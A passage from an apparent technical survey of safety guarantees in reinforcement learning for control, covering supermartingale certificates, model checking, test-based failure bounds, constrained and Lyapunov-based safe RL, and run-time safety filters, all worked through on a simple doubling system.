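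When V is a neural network, the search for it uses the same loop of training and counterexamples as the search for a Lyapunov function, but the verifier must also bound an expected value. It divides the noise range into cells, bounds V on each cell by interval arithmetic, and weights the bounds by the cells' probabilities, because an average over sampled noise would not be a proof. It does this at grid points and, as before, uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. In the bounded-noise example with V = |x|, about 44 grid points are enough.

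Žikelić and colleagues verified probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. In a second experiment, they started from briefly trained policies. Verification failed on all three tasks when the policy was fixed, but succeeded on two, with probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9%, when the method could also change the policy. The method therefore often certifies a different policy from the one reinforcement learning produced.

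Guaranteeing a higher probability requires a steeper V. For p = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe states, and a function that steep requires a very fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. (In the doubling example, the logarithm is 9x² - 2.25.) With this change and tighter Lipschitz bounds, they verified 99.9999% on four two-dimensional tasks in about three minutes or less on average. Their version of the older method could not get past 80% on the pendulum within half an hour. In three dimensions, they reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. In four dimensions, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. All of this assumes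 a known model and bounded noise.

### Exact probabilities for a finite model

If the system has finitely many states, no certificate is necessary. Fixing the policy turns a Markov decision process, a model that lists the probability of each next state for every state and action, into a Markov chain. The chance h_k(s) of failing within k steps from state s then satisfies

h_(k+1)(s) = sum over s' of P(s' | s)·h_k(s'),

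with h = 1 at every failed state. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM solves equations of this kind.

A coarse version of the doubling system has the states 0, ±0.5 and ±1, the policy u = -2x clipped to |u| ≤ 1, and noise of ±0.5 with probability 10% each and ±1 with probability 1% each. Any state beyond ±1 counts as a failure. From the middle states, 0 and ±0.5, the noise-free next state is 0, so the system moves to ±1 with probability 2%. From the edge states, ±1, it fails with probability 11%, stays where it is with probability 78% and returns to the middle with probability 11%. Applying the equation repeatedly gives a probability of failure within ten steps of 5.5% from the middle and 47% from the edge. From the middle, the probability of failure within 100 steps is 60%, and the average time to failure is 109 steps.

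Model checkers also handle requirements about behavior over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must repeatedly visit two rooms and must never enter the conference room while it is occupied.

The probabilities are exact for the finite model, but most robots have continuous states, and rounding these to the model's states introduces an error at every step. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the finite model therefore has to grow with the length of time it covers, which restricts this approach to fixed, finite horizons.

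In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) connect finite models with certificates. The policy receives a reward of 1 at every step spent in a target set that it never leaves, so 1/(1 - γ) minus the value function is the expected discounted number of steps outside the target. They prove that this difference falls on average at every state outside the target, provided that the policy reaches the target with probability one and the expected time to reach it is bounded. The construction is the random counterpart of the earlier one, which used a cost of 1 outside a target set and 0 inside it. They prove similar results for temporal requirements and for continuous states, but tested them only on a finite grid world, where they could solve for the value function exactly and confirm the probabilities with PRISM. If a neural network approximated the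 value function, the decrease condition would still have to be checked.

### Counting failures in test runs

Testing needs no model at all. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 - p)^n. If this is below 5%, the clean record would have been a surprise, so the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which

(1 - p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 - p is about -p, which gives p ≈ -ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability at 95% confidence, and lowering that bound to one in a million requires three million runs without a failure.

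The rule assumes that the tester draws starting states independently from the same distribution as in use. In the noise-free clipped doubling system, every test that starts between -0.9 and 0.9 succeeds. If the starts in use are uniform between -1.1 and 1.1, one run in eleven diverges, no matter how many tests the policy passed. The failure rate also depends on the length of the run. The coarse system above fails in 5.5% of ten-step runs and 60% of hundred-step runs.

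The tester must also choose the policy before the test. If someone tests 100 policies and keeps one that had no failures, there were 100 chances for a policy to pass by luck, so the safe bound rises from 3/n to ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n.

Unlike a deliberate search for counterexamples, random testing yields a bound even when it finds no failure.

### Stability from a finite sample

A failure within a fixed time is visible in a test run, whereas convergence is a property of the infinite future. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* nevertheless aims to establish mean-square stability from M runs of T steps each, without a model. For every step the experimenter computes

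D = L(x_next) - L(x) + α₃·c(x),

where L is a candidate Lyapunov function and c(x) is the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum C. The theorem has two main conditions. The average of D over all the data must be at most -ε, and the runs must be long enough:

T ≥ (b/ε)^(1/(1 - s)), with b = (α₂ + α₃)·C.

Here α₂ is a constant for which L ≤ α₂·c, and s, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. The loop is then stable with probability at least

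1 - exp(-2M·[(ε - 2b·T^(s-1))/((2α₂ + α₃)·C)]²).

More runs shrink the exponential term. Longer runs reduce 2b·T^(s-1), the error from stopping at a finite time.

However, no data set can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem as stated never applies. Along one run, the differences L(x_next) - L(x) sum to the last value of L minus the first, and both values lie between 0 and α₂·C. The average of D therefore cannot be lower than -α₂·C/T, so the first condition requires T ≤ α₂·C/ε. The second requires T to be at least b/ε, which is larger. If b/ε is below 1, the first condition rules out even a single step.

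The conflict arises with the paper's own settings. With α₂ = 0.01, the smallest value its Lyapunov function allows, T would have to be at least 150,000 but no more than 100,000. The experiment used 20 runs of 250 steps. Even with infinitely long runs, the formula would require more than 90 billion of them to give 95% confidence.

Another assumption limits the total distance, summed over time, between the distribution of states and its final form. The noise-free halving loop violates this assumption from any continuous range of starting states. The state approaches 0 without ever being exactly 0, which is a complete mismatch at every step under the paper's measure of distance, so the total keeps growing.

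The experiment still supports the training method, which adds L at the final state to the usual sum of costs. In simulation, the resulting policy balanced the pole and brought the cart back to the centre from several starting positions. The standard algorithm's policy left the cart off-centre and the pole oscillating.

### How much data stabilisation can need

For some systems, no algorithm can learn a stabilising controller from a moderate amount of data. An example is the doubling system x_next = 2x + bu + w, where b is known to be either 0.01 or -0.01. A gain that stabilises the system for one value of b makes it diverge for the other, so the learner has to find the sign of b. Inputs of size 1 shift the next state by only 0.01, so if the noise w has standard deviation 1, finding the sign takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, samples.

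Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, built this difficulty into a chain of states. The action enters at one end, and every link multiplies the signal by μ < 1 until it reaches a state that needs stabilising. The sign of the last link is unknown, and the signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. Let κ be the number of steps an action needs to influence every state. They prove that any algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 1 - δ on all systems of this class needs at least

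N ≥ (1/(2σ_u²))·(1/μ)^(2κ-2)·((1 - μ)/μ)²·ln(1/(3δ))

samples, where σ_u² limits the average squared size of the exploratory actions. With μ = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 240 samples for κ = 5, 250,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20.

This is a worst case over a class, and many systems are much easier. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the data needed grows at most exponentially with κ, so a high-dimensional system is manageable if its actions reach every state within a few steps. In their hard example, random noise disturbs only one state, which makes the links hard to measure. They left open whether noise on all states would remove the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that it does not. In its class of systems, noise excites every state and identification can be easy. The data needed for stabilisation still grows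 exponentially with the dimension, because a model can be accurate by the usual measures but not accurate enough to choose a stabilising gain.

### What follows for one particular run

The methods attach their probabilities to different things, and someone watching a single machine can conclude correspondingly different things.

| Guarantee | Source of the probability | Conclusion about one run |
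|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure stability | Future noise | It will converge, with no fixed deadline |
| Reach-avoid certificate | Future noise | A bound on the chance of failure from its present state |
| Model checking | Noise in the finite model | The exact chance from its present state, if the model is right |
| No failures in n tests | Starting states, noise and the choice of tests | A bound on the average chance over all starts |
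| Stability learned from data, with confidence 1 - δ | The data used for training | None beyond that confidence: the loop is stable or it is not |

A certificate can be used to bound the risk from the current state while the machine runs. In the Gaussian example, the chance of reaching 0.9 before the target is at most V(x)/154 from any state in between. This bound is 0.65% at x = 0.5 and 5.6% at x = 0.7, so an operator can see it rise. The test-run bound does not update in this way, and a policy that fails in 0.1% of runs may fail every time from one particular start. Limits on expected cost, which many constrained training methods use, also allow a rare run to be very bad. The confidence bounds of Gaussian process models depend on both the data and the modelling assumptions.

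The certificate's bound is valid only while the real dynamics match the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests this during a single run. Without noise, one step on which V fails to decrease would reveal a mismatch, but with noise such steps are normal even when the model is right. The monitor therefore uses a betting scheme to accumulate evidence over many steps. In one example, a robot climbs towards a target and, according to the model, slips back with probability 1/4. Each slip scores 3/4 and each forward step scores -1/4, so the expected score is zero if the model is right. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step, and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ·score after it. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. As long as the expected-decrease condition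 holds, the wealth is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Detecting a real change can take a long time. Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee a 95% chance of an alarm after about 4,800 observations if the average score rises to 0.1, and after a hundred times as many if it rises to 0.01. In one experiment, they weakened a linear controller's feedback by 20%, and all three versions of the monitor raised the alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. When they weakened the feedback by 5%, the condition failed at every step, but each version raised the alarm in fewer than half of the runs.

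## Keeping the agent within limits while it learns

Reinforcement learning tries actions whose effects are unknown, and on a real machine one bad trial can cause damage. Safe reinforcement learning therefore aims for both a final policy that respects stated limits and a training process that never breaks them. A method can achieve one without the other. Suppose training on the doubling system, x_next = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, moves the gain a in u = -ax from 0.5 to 1.5. The final policy converges from every state with |x| < 1. But under the early policies, |x| grows past 1, and no policy can then bring it back.

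### Limits on expected cost

Most research on the final policy uses the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a constraint cost d in addition to its ordinary cost c, and the training algorithm has to solve

minimise E[c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + …] subject to E[d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + …] ≤ D.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that has to reach its destination quickly but may drive through obstacles at most five times on average.

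The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can far exceed it. Suppose a policy has a constraint cost of 100 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest. Its expected cost is 1, so it meets a limit of 1, as does a policy with a cost of 1 in every run. Testing may not reveal the difference, because a batch of 100 test runs has a 37% chance of containing no bad runs, in which case the measured cost is zero.

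The limit does rule out frequent disasters. If constraint costs are never negative, the probability that a run's total constraint cost is 100 or more is at most D/100, because a higher probability would push the average above D. A designer can also limit the probability of failure directly by setting d to 1 on the step where the system first fails and 0 on all others, since the expected total then equals that probability. With D = 0, the probability of any violation must be zero.

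### Lagrangian methods and constrained updates

Lagrangian methods put a price λ on the constraint cost. The training algorithm minimises the ordinary cost plus λ times the constraint cost, and adjusts the price according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(constraint cost - D)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose the doubling system has no action limits, the ordinary cost is x², and the constraint cost is u², whose total must not exceed 3.5 when the system starts at x = 1. At λ = 0 the best policy is u = -2x, which reaches zero in one step and has a constraint cost of 4. With η = 0.1 and the best policy for each new λ, the constraint cost falls from 4 to 3.71, 3.63, 3.59 and eventually 3.5, which it reaches at λ = 0.116 with the policy u = -1.85x. This final policy meets the limit, but every policy before it exceeded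 the limit.

In practice, algorithms also change λ while the policy is still improving, which can make the constraint cost swing above and below the limit. *CSPO* (2026) still tests how well a new method dampens these oscillations and how quickly it gets back within the limit. Chow and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, once training has converged.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update instead. It estimates how a small change in the policy's weights would affect both costs, then picks the best change that keeps the predicted constraint cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. Chow and colleagues describe its policies as safe during training, but this depends on how accurate the predictions are. In the example, the policy u = -1.8x has a constraint cost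 of 3.375. A straight-line extrapolation from there predicts that the cost will reach the limit at u = -1.853x, but the actual cost at that point is 3.51. Estimating the costs from a finite number of runs adds error.

### Spending a budget step by step

Chow and colleagues replace the limit on the whole run with a condition on single steps. They start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit and construct a nonnegative function L with L(x_0) ≤ D. A new policy must then satisfy, at every state,

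d(x, u) + E[L(x_next)] ≤ L(x).

L works like a remaining budget, because at each step it must fall in expectation by at least the constraint cost d. Summing the inequality over a run cancels the intermediate values of L, so the expected total constraint cost is at most L(x_0), which is at most D. Chow and colleagues call L a Lyapunov function, but it does not prove convergence, because it may stay constant wherever d is zero.

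To construct L, they take the baseline's expected constraint cost from each state and distribute the unused part of the budget over the steps of the run. In the doubling system, the halving policy u = -1.5x has a constraint cost of 3x², which leaves 0.5 unused at x = 1. With L = 3.5x² and u = -ax, the condition becomes

a² + 3.5·(2 - a)² ≤ 3.5,

which holds for a between 1.26 and 1.85. The gain may even vary from state to state within this range, and the total from x = 1 still cannot exceed 3.5. The best choice for the ordinary cost is u = -1.85x, the policy that the Lagrangian method also ends with. This time the algorithm reaches it without breaking the limit on the way.

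For a finite model, Chow and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure yields policies that all meet the limit and never increase the ordinary cost. The proof assumes exact expected costs and a baseline that meets the limit. It does not guarantee the procedure reaches the best policy.

They tested the method on the vehicle example, in a 25-by-25 grid where 5% of moves go in a random direction. With a known model, their policy iteration met the limit at every obstacle density and performed well. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most cases, but numerical problems made it exceed the limit on dense grids. In a second experiment, the algorithms learned by trial and error with neural networks, starting from a randomised policy that could be unsafe. Once the Lyapunov-based algorithms had found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe, whereas the Lagrangian method was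 more likely to violate the limit during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, 2019) addressed continuous actions, such as motor torques, which the earlier algorithms could not easily handle.

### Current benchmark results

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a humanoid incurs a constraint cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. In another, a spider-like robot has to keep some of its legs off the ground. Two of the methods are Lagrangian, another shows the policy how much of its budget remains, and another alternates between improving the reward and reducing the constraint cost.

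Each method trained for 500 million steps, usually ten times per task. Each final policy ran for 128 test episodes. No method was best across all tasks. Tomilin and colleagues also tried training from camera images instead of exact measurements, and concluded that learning safe policies this way "remains largely unsolved".

A policy counted as safe if its average constraint cost per episode was below 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same threshold on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, an older benchmark. Under this threshold, the humanoid could break the speed limit on 24 steps of every episode and still count as safe. Tomilin and colleagues' formal problem requires the threshold to hold from every starting state, but their test averages over episodes. A failure that occurs in 1% of episodes also has a 28% chance of not appearing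 in 128 episodes. The results are useful for comparing training methods, but they do not show that a policy is safe enough for a particular machine.

### Learning inside a certified region

A training process that never breaks its limits needs some knowledge of the dynamics before the first trial. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a rough dynamics model, a Lyapunov function V and a policy that is stable in a small region around the target. Their algorithm then enlarges that region with data that it collects inside it:

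1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. For each state and action it gives a predicted next state and an error bar σ, and the true next state lies within β·σ of the prediction.
2. Compute the highest value that V could have at the next state, given this error. The certified region is the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c in which even this highest value is below V(x).
3. Among the states and actions that are sure to lead back into the region, try the one with the widest error bar.
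4. Add the measurement to the data, improve the policy and repeat.

The doubling system illustrates how the region grows. Let x_next = 2x + u + g(x) with |u| ≤ 1, and suppose all that is known about g is that g(0) = 0 and that g changes by at most 0.4 per unit of x. This bound replaces the Gaussian process in the example. The policy is u = -1.5x clipped to the action limits, and V = |x|. Without g, V falls by 0.5|x| per step when |x| ≤ 2/3 and by 1 - |x| when |x| is larger. Since g can add at most 0.4|x| to the next value of V, V is certain to fall when 0 < |x| < 0.714.

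If g measures zero at 0.7 and -0.7, the error just above 0.7 is at most 0.4·(x - 0.7), and the certified region grows to |x| < 0.914. Measurements of zero at 0.9 and -0.9 then extend it to |x| < 0.971. Each measurement is taken at a state that is already certified.

Exploratory actions need not reduce V, as long as the next state stays in the region. In the initial region, the learner can try u = 0 at x = 0.2, because the next state is at most 0.48. It cannot try u = 0 at x = 0.5, because the next state could be 1.2, which is outside the region.

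For the real algorithm, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, no measurement ever takes the state outside the region of attraction. This probability covers the whole of learning. The proof requires

β = B + 4s·√(G + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s bounds the measurement noise, G measures how much information the data so far could provide, and B limits how large and irregular the unknown part of the dynamics can be. The designer has to supply B, and if it is too small, the guarantee fails. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that sensors measure the full state. Their result on how far the region grows assumes in addition that the learner can reach any state in the region.

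The algorithm checks V only on a grid of states. To cover the states between grid points, it requires V to fall by an extra margin proportional to the grid spacing. Close to the target, this margin is larger than V itself, so the check cannot succeed and the argument relies on the initial safe region instead. Like other grid-based checks, this one is practical only for systems with a few state variables.

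In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. In the initial model, the mass was too low and there was no friction, and the policy based on it worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was larger and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

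Berkenkamp and colleagues take some shortcuts in their implementation. They use a discounted value function as V, which can rise even along a stable trajectory. This can shrink the certified region but not make it wrong, because the algorithm checks directly that V decreases. More seriously, they set β to 2 instead of the theoretical value, which would have required more data. Two standard deviations cover a single Gaussian prediction with a probability of about 95%, but the certificate requires the bounds to hold at all grid points at once, so the experiment does not have the theorem's 1 - δ guarantee. They also simplify the policy update, so they lose the proof that the region keeps growing.

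*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) applies similar error bounds to whole planned trajectories. Each plan must end in a safe terminal set, as in standard model predictive control. This guarantees, with high probability, that the state stays within its limits throughout learning. The paper uses the method to explore a pendulum's dynamics safely and to solve a cart-and-pole task with safety limits.

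### Adding a Lyapunov condition to the training loss

Other methods do without a dynamics model and train a Lyapunov function together with the policy. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, use a network L whose output is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. L learns to predict the future cost, either as a discounted total or as a sum over the next N steps. Thorat (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control*, gives the total without discounting, which fits the theory better. The policy's loss contains the term

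λ · average of [ L(x_next) - L(x) + α·c(x) ],

where α is a positive constant and λ grows as long as the average is above zero.

Han and colleagues state a theorem that the loop is stable if this average is at most zero over the states the loop visits in the long run. The condition is circular. In the long run, the distribution of states is the same before and after a step, so the averages of L(x_next) and L(x) cancel for any L with a finite average, and L contributes nothing to the proof. The condition then requires α times the average cost to be at most zero, which is true only if the long-run cost is already zero.

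During training, the average covers a finite set of stored steps, so decreases at many states can outweigh increases at others. For example, if states are sampled evenly from |x| ≤ 1.1 under the clipped doubling policy, without the unknown term g, then L = |x| falls by 0.147 per step on average. With |x| as the cost, the condition therefore holds for any α up to 0.26. But one in eleven of the sampled states has |x| > 1, and all of these diverge.

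Han and colleagues tested their Lyapunov-based method on a simulated gene network, where the policy had to make the concentration of a protein follow a reference signal. All trajectories from 20 random starting states converged under their policy, whereas those under SAC, a standard algorithm, diverged. Their policies also continued to work when the researchers changed the parameters of the gene network or the length of the pole in the cart-and-pole task, while SAC's failed. In tests where the cart was pushed suddenly, predicting costs over fewer steps made the policy more robust. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) builds on the same design and adds two parameters that the algorithm adjusts during training.

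Later methods count only the violations, so that decreases elsewhere cannot cancel them. The loss of Gill and Constantiescu contains the average of

max(0, L(x_next) - L(x) + m),

with time steps of length 1 and a required decrease m. In the doubling example with m = 0, this average is 0.0045. The loss is close to zero even though one in eleven of the sampled states diverges. A loss of exactly zero would still cover only the sampled states, and the condition could fail between them, as in the earlier pendulum example.

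Gill and Constantiescu nevertheless propose treating the loss as a stability certificate when it converges to zero. They note that the loss cannot reach zero when m is positive, because L is already at its minimum at the target, so they suggest using m = 0 for the certificate. In their pendulum plots, L still rises at some states, although at fewer than with two older methods. They leave stability guarantees for their algorithms to future work. Formally checking the trained L could prove stability, but it would require the dynamics model that these methods are designed to avoid.

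Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, train on sequences of up to 20 steps. Their condition requires V to fall by at least 15% per step:

V(x_k) ≤ 0.85^k · V(x_0).

The algorithm labels each stored state according to whether the distance to the target has shrunk fast enough since the start of the sequence. It uses the labels to train V, and rewards the policy for making V fall faster than the condition requires. Longer sequences show whether the state is really converging, but they contain more noise.

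Zhang and colleagues trained five policies with each method and tested the best one from 100 starting states. The table shows how often the state came within 0.01 of the target. LAC is the method of Han and colleagues, POLYC is another Lyapunov-based method, and SAC and PPO are standard algorithms.

| Task | MSACL | LAC | POLYC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
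| Pendulum | 98% | 78% | 69% | 74% | 0% |
| Ducted fan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Two-link robot arm | 100% | 100% | 60% | 67% | 48% |
| Car following a path | 99% | 17% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MSACL did best or tied for best on every task, but a Lyapunov loss does not always help, since LAC did far worse than the standard algorithms on the car. The quadrotor first came within 0.01 of the target after about 50 steps and then stayed within 0.05, but it was within 0.01 for only about 620 of the remaining 950 steps. By the earlier rule of 3/n, even a policy that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could have a failure rate of 3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal stability guarantee, and plan to combine it with verification tools.

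### Guarantees during and after training

The methods differ in when their guarantees apply as well as in what they guarantee.

| Method | During training | Final policy | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | None | Expected cost within the limit, if training converges | A measurable constraint cost |
| CPO | Expected cost within the limit, apart from prediction and sampling errors | The same | Small updates |
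| Chow and colleagues | Expected cost within the limit at every iteration | The same | A baseline within the limit and exact expected costs |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | State stays in the region of attraction, with probability 1 - δ | Stable in the certified region, with the same probability | A stable initial policy, V and a bound on the unknown dynamics |
| Lyapunov loss | None | None; test results only | Stored data |

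The lack of a guarantee during training matters less if the agent trains in a simulator, where violations do no damage. Many model-free methods need a simulator anyway. A real robot making 50 decisions per second would take almost four months to complete the 500 million steps in each of Tomilin and colleagues' training runs. Berkenkamp and colleagues needed only 50 measurements, few enough to collect on a real machine, but their method requires more prior knowledge and a state with few dimensions. A safety filter that corrects actions during training can protect a machine whose learning method has no guarantee of its own.

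## Filters that correct unsafe actions at run time

A safety filter sits between a policy and the machine. At every step the policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it on if it is safe and otherwise replaces it, usually with the nearest safe action. To decide what is safe, the filter needs a control invariant set S. This is a set of allowed states from each of which at least one available action leads back into S. The safe actions at x are then

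U(x) = { u : f(x, u) ∈ S }.

A system that starts in S and only receives actions from U(x) stays in S. This holds for any policy, including a very large network, a partly trained one or one that always proposes the worst action. An engineer has to prove that S is control invariant under the dynamics model and that the filter always returns an action from U(x). Unlike a certificate for the policy, this proof remains valid when the policy's weights change.

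The limits an engineer writes down often do not form a control invariant set, as the limit |x| ≤ 3 showed earlier for the doubling system, x_next = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1. The state 1.5 obeys the tighter limit |x| ≤ 2, but no sequence of actions can keep the system within that limit. A filter that checked only the next state would accept u = -1, which leads to 2, where every action breaks the limit. The largest control invariant set is |x| ≤ 1.

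Suppose the limit is |x| ≤ 1 and the policy proposes u = 0 at x = 0.9. The next state would be 1.8, so the filter changes the action to -0.8, the smallest correction that keeps the state within the limit, and the state moves to 1. At x = 1, the only safe action is -1, which gives 2 - 1 = 1. If the policy keeps proposing 0, the state stays safely at 1 but never converges to 0.

### Shields and Hamilton-Jacobi safe sets

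A shield works with a model that has finitely many states. The computation starts with all allowed states as S_0 and repeatedly deletes those from which every action risks leaving the set:

S_(i+1) = { s ∈ S_i : for some action, every possible next state is in S_i }.

Suppose the states of the doubling system are the multiples of 0.5 from -2 to 2, and the actions are the multiples of 0.5 from -1 to 1. The first round deletes ±2, the second deletes ±1.5, and later rounds delete nothing. The shield is a table of the safe actions in the remaining states. All five actions are safe at 0, three are safe at each of ±0.5, and one is safe at each of ±1. At run time the filter only has to look up the current state. For a continuous system, each state of the model stands for a cell of real states, and its list of possible next states must include every cell that can be reached from any real state in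 the cell.

Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute a safety margin for continuous states. Let l(x) be the margin to the nearest limit, here 2 - |x|, which is negative once the state breaks the limit. The best margin that any policy can maintain over N steps satisfies

V_0(x) = l(x), V_(N+1)(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V_N(f(x, u)) }.

The states with V_N(x) ≥ 0 are those from which some policy can obey the limits for N steps. In the doubling system they form the interval |x| ≤ 1 + 1/2^N, whose bound shrinks from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and approaches 1. These sets approach the true safe set from outside, so stopping the recursion early is risky. After ten rounds the interval is |x| ≤ 1.001, which still includes states just above 1 from which every policy eventually breaks the limits. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. To allow for a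 disturbance w, the engineer inserts a minimum over w after the maximum over u. With |w| ≤ 0.1 added to the doubling system, the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.9.

Both methods find the largest safe set, up to the precision of the grid, so the filter intervenes only when necessary. The offline computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with other grid-based methods, but looking up the result at run time takes little computation.

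### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set by a formula, as the states with b(x) ≥ 0, and restricts how fast the state may approach the edge. Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time filter, which for a linear restriction is

minimise |u - u_proposed|² subject to b(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 - α)·b(x),

with α between 0 and 1. If b is nonnegative now, it is nonnegative after the step, so the set is invariant. For the doubling system, b = 1 - |x| works. At x = 0.9 with α = 1, the filter again returns -0.8. With α = 0.5, b may fall only from 0.1 to 0.05, so the filter returns -0.85 and the state moves to 0.95. A smaller α makes the filter brake earlier and more gently.

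The filter works only if every state with b(x) ≥ 0 has an action that meets the condition. The function b = 2 - |x| fails this test because no action works at x = 2. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that finding a valid b is the hard part of this design, especially when the actions have limits. An engineer can derive b by hand or train a network as b and verify it, but the set where b(x) ≥ 0 is usually smaller than the largest safe set. The online optimization problem has one constraint and stays small even for systems with many state variables. In continuous time, if the action enters the dynamics linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

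### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans an escape route at every step. It searches for T actions that

minimise |u_0 - u_proposed|²

subject to the dynamics model, the limits on every planned state and action, and the condition that the last state lies in a small invariant terminal set. The filter applies u_0 and plans again. If the proposed action leaves an escape route open, it passes unchanged. An allowed plan at one step guarantees one at the next, by the same argument as for model predictive control.

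For the doubling system, the terminal set can again be the interval |x| ≤ 2/3. At x = 0.9 with T = 5, the next state must be at most 0.979 so that the system can reach the interval in four more steps. The filter therefore changes u = 0 to -0.821. With T = 10 it returns -0.801. Longer plans bring the filter closer to the smallest possible correction, but they take more computation.

Model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation of one fixed backup policy. It accepts the proposed action if the backup policy could bring the system to safety afterwards, and otherwise applies the backup action. If the backup is the clipped halving policy and the proposed action is always 0, the state goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and then alternates between 0.6 and 0.3.

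| Design | Offline | Online | Growth with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Safe actions for each state of a finite model | Table lookup | Exponential, offline |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Safety margin on a grid | Evaluation of the margin | Exponential, offline |
| Control barrier function | A valid b | One small optimisation | Mild online, but b becomes harder to find |
| Predictive filter | A small terminal set | A plan of T steps | Moderate online for linear models; nonlinear plans can be slow or fail to solve |

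### Adding convergence

A filter can also stop a convergent policy from reaching its target. Suppose a robot drives straight towards its target and a round obstacle is centred on its path. The filter cancels the forward motion at the obstacle, and the policy proposes no sideways motion, so the robot stops there permanently. Without the obstacle, the unfiltered policy would reach the target.

Convergence is easier to preserve near the target than across all of S. If the policy has a Lyapunov function V, and the filter never intervenes where V is below some level, the filtered and unfiltered loops are identical in that region and the existing proof still applies there. To extend the guarantee to all of S, an engineer has to show that the filtered loop enters that region from every starting state in S.

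The alternative is to make the filter enforce a decrease as well:

V(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 - κ)·V(x), with κ between 0 and 1.

The equilibrium is then asymptotically stable by Lyapunov's theorem, whatever action the policy proposes. V must be a control Lyapunov function, and every state in S must have an action that satisfies both the decrease condition on V and the safety condition. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose S to be a set of the form V(x) ≤ c, because a decrease in V then keeps the state in S.

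In the doubling system with V = |x| and κ = 0.1, the filter can enforce this decrease for |x| up to 1/1.1, or about 0.909. At x = 0.9 the filter changes u = 0 to -0.99, the state moves to 0.81, and it keeps shrinking by 10% per step. The policy has less freedom, however, because the filter now also corrects u = 0 at x = 0.1, where that action is safe. A compromise is to require the decrease only while V is above some level, and to require only that V stays below that level once it is there. The state then converges to a small set, where the filter allows any action that keeps the state inside.

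A predictive filter can use the planning cost from model predictive control as V. At each step, the planner's action lowers V by at least that step's cost. If the filter requires only half that decrease, the planner's action is always valid, and the filter usually has some freedom to follow the policy.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

Filters need computing power and good sensor data at every step, and humanoid robots are short of both. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore apply a filter only during training, in simulation. For a point robot whose policy sets the velocity v directly, let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle and a the unit vector pointing away from it. The filter has a closed-form solution:

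v_safe = v + max(0, -αh - aᵀv)·a.

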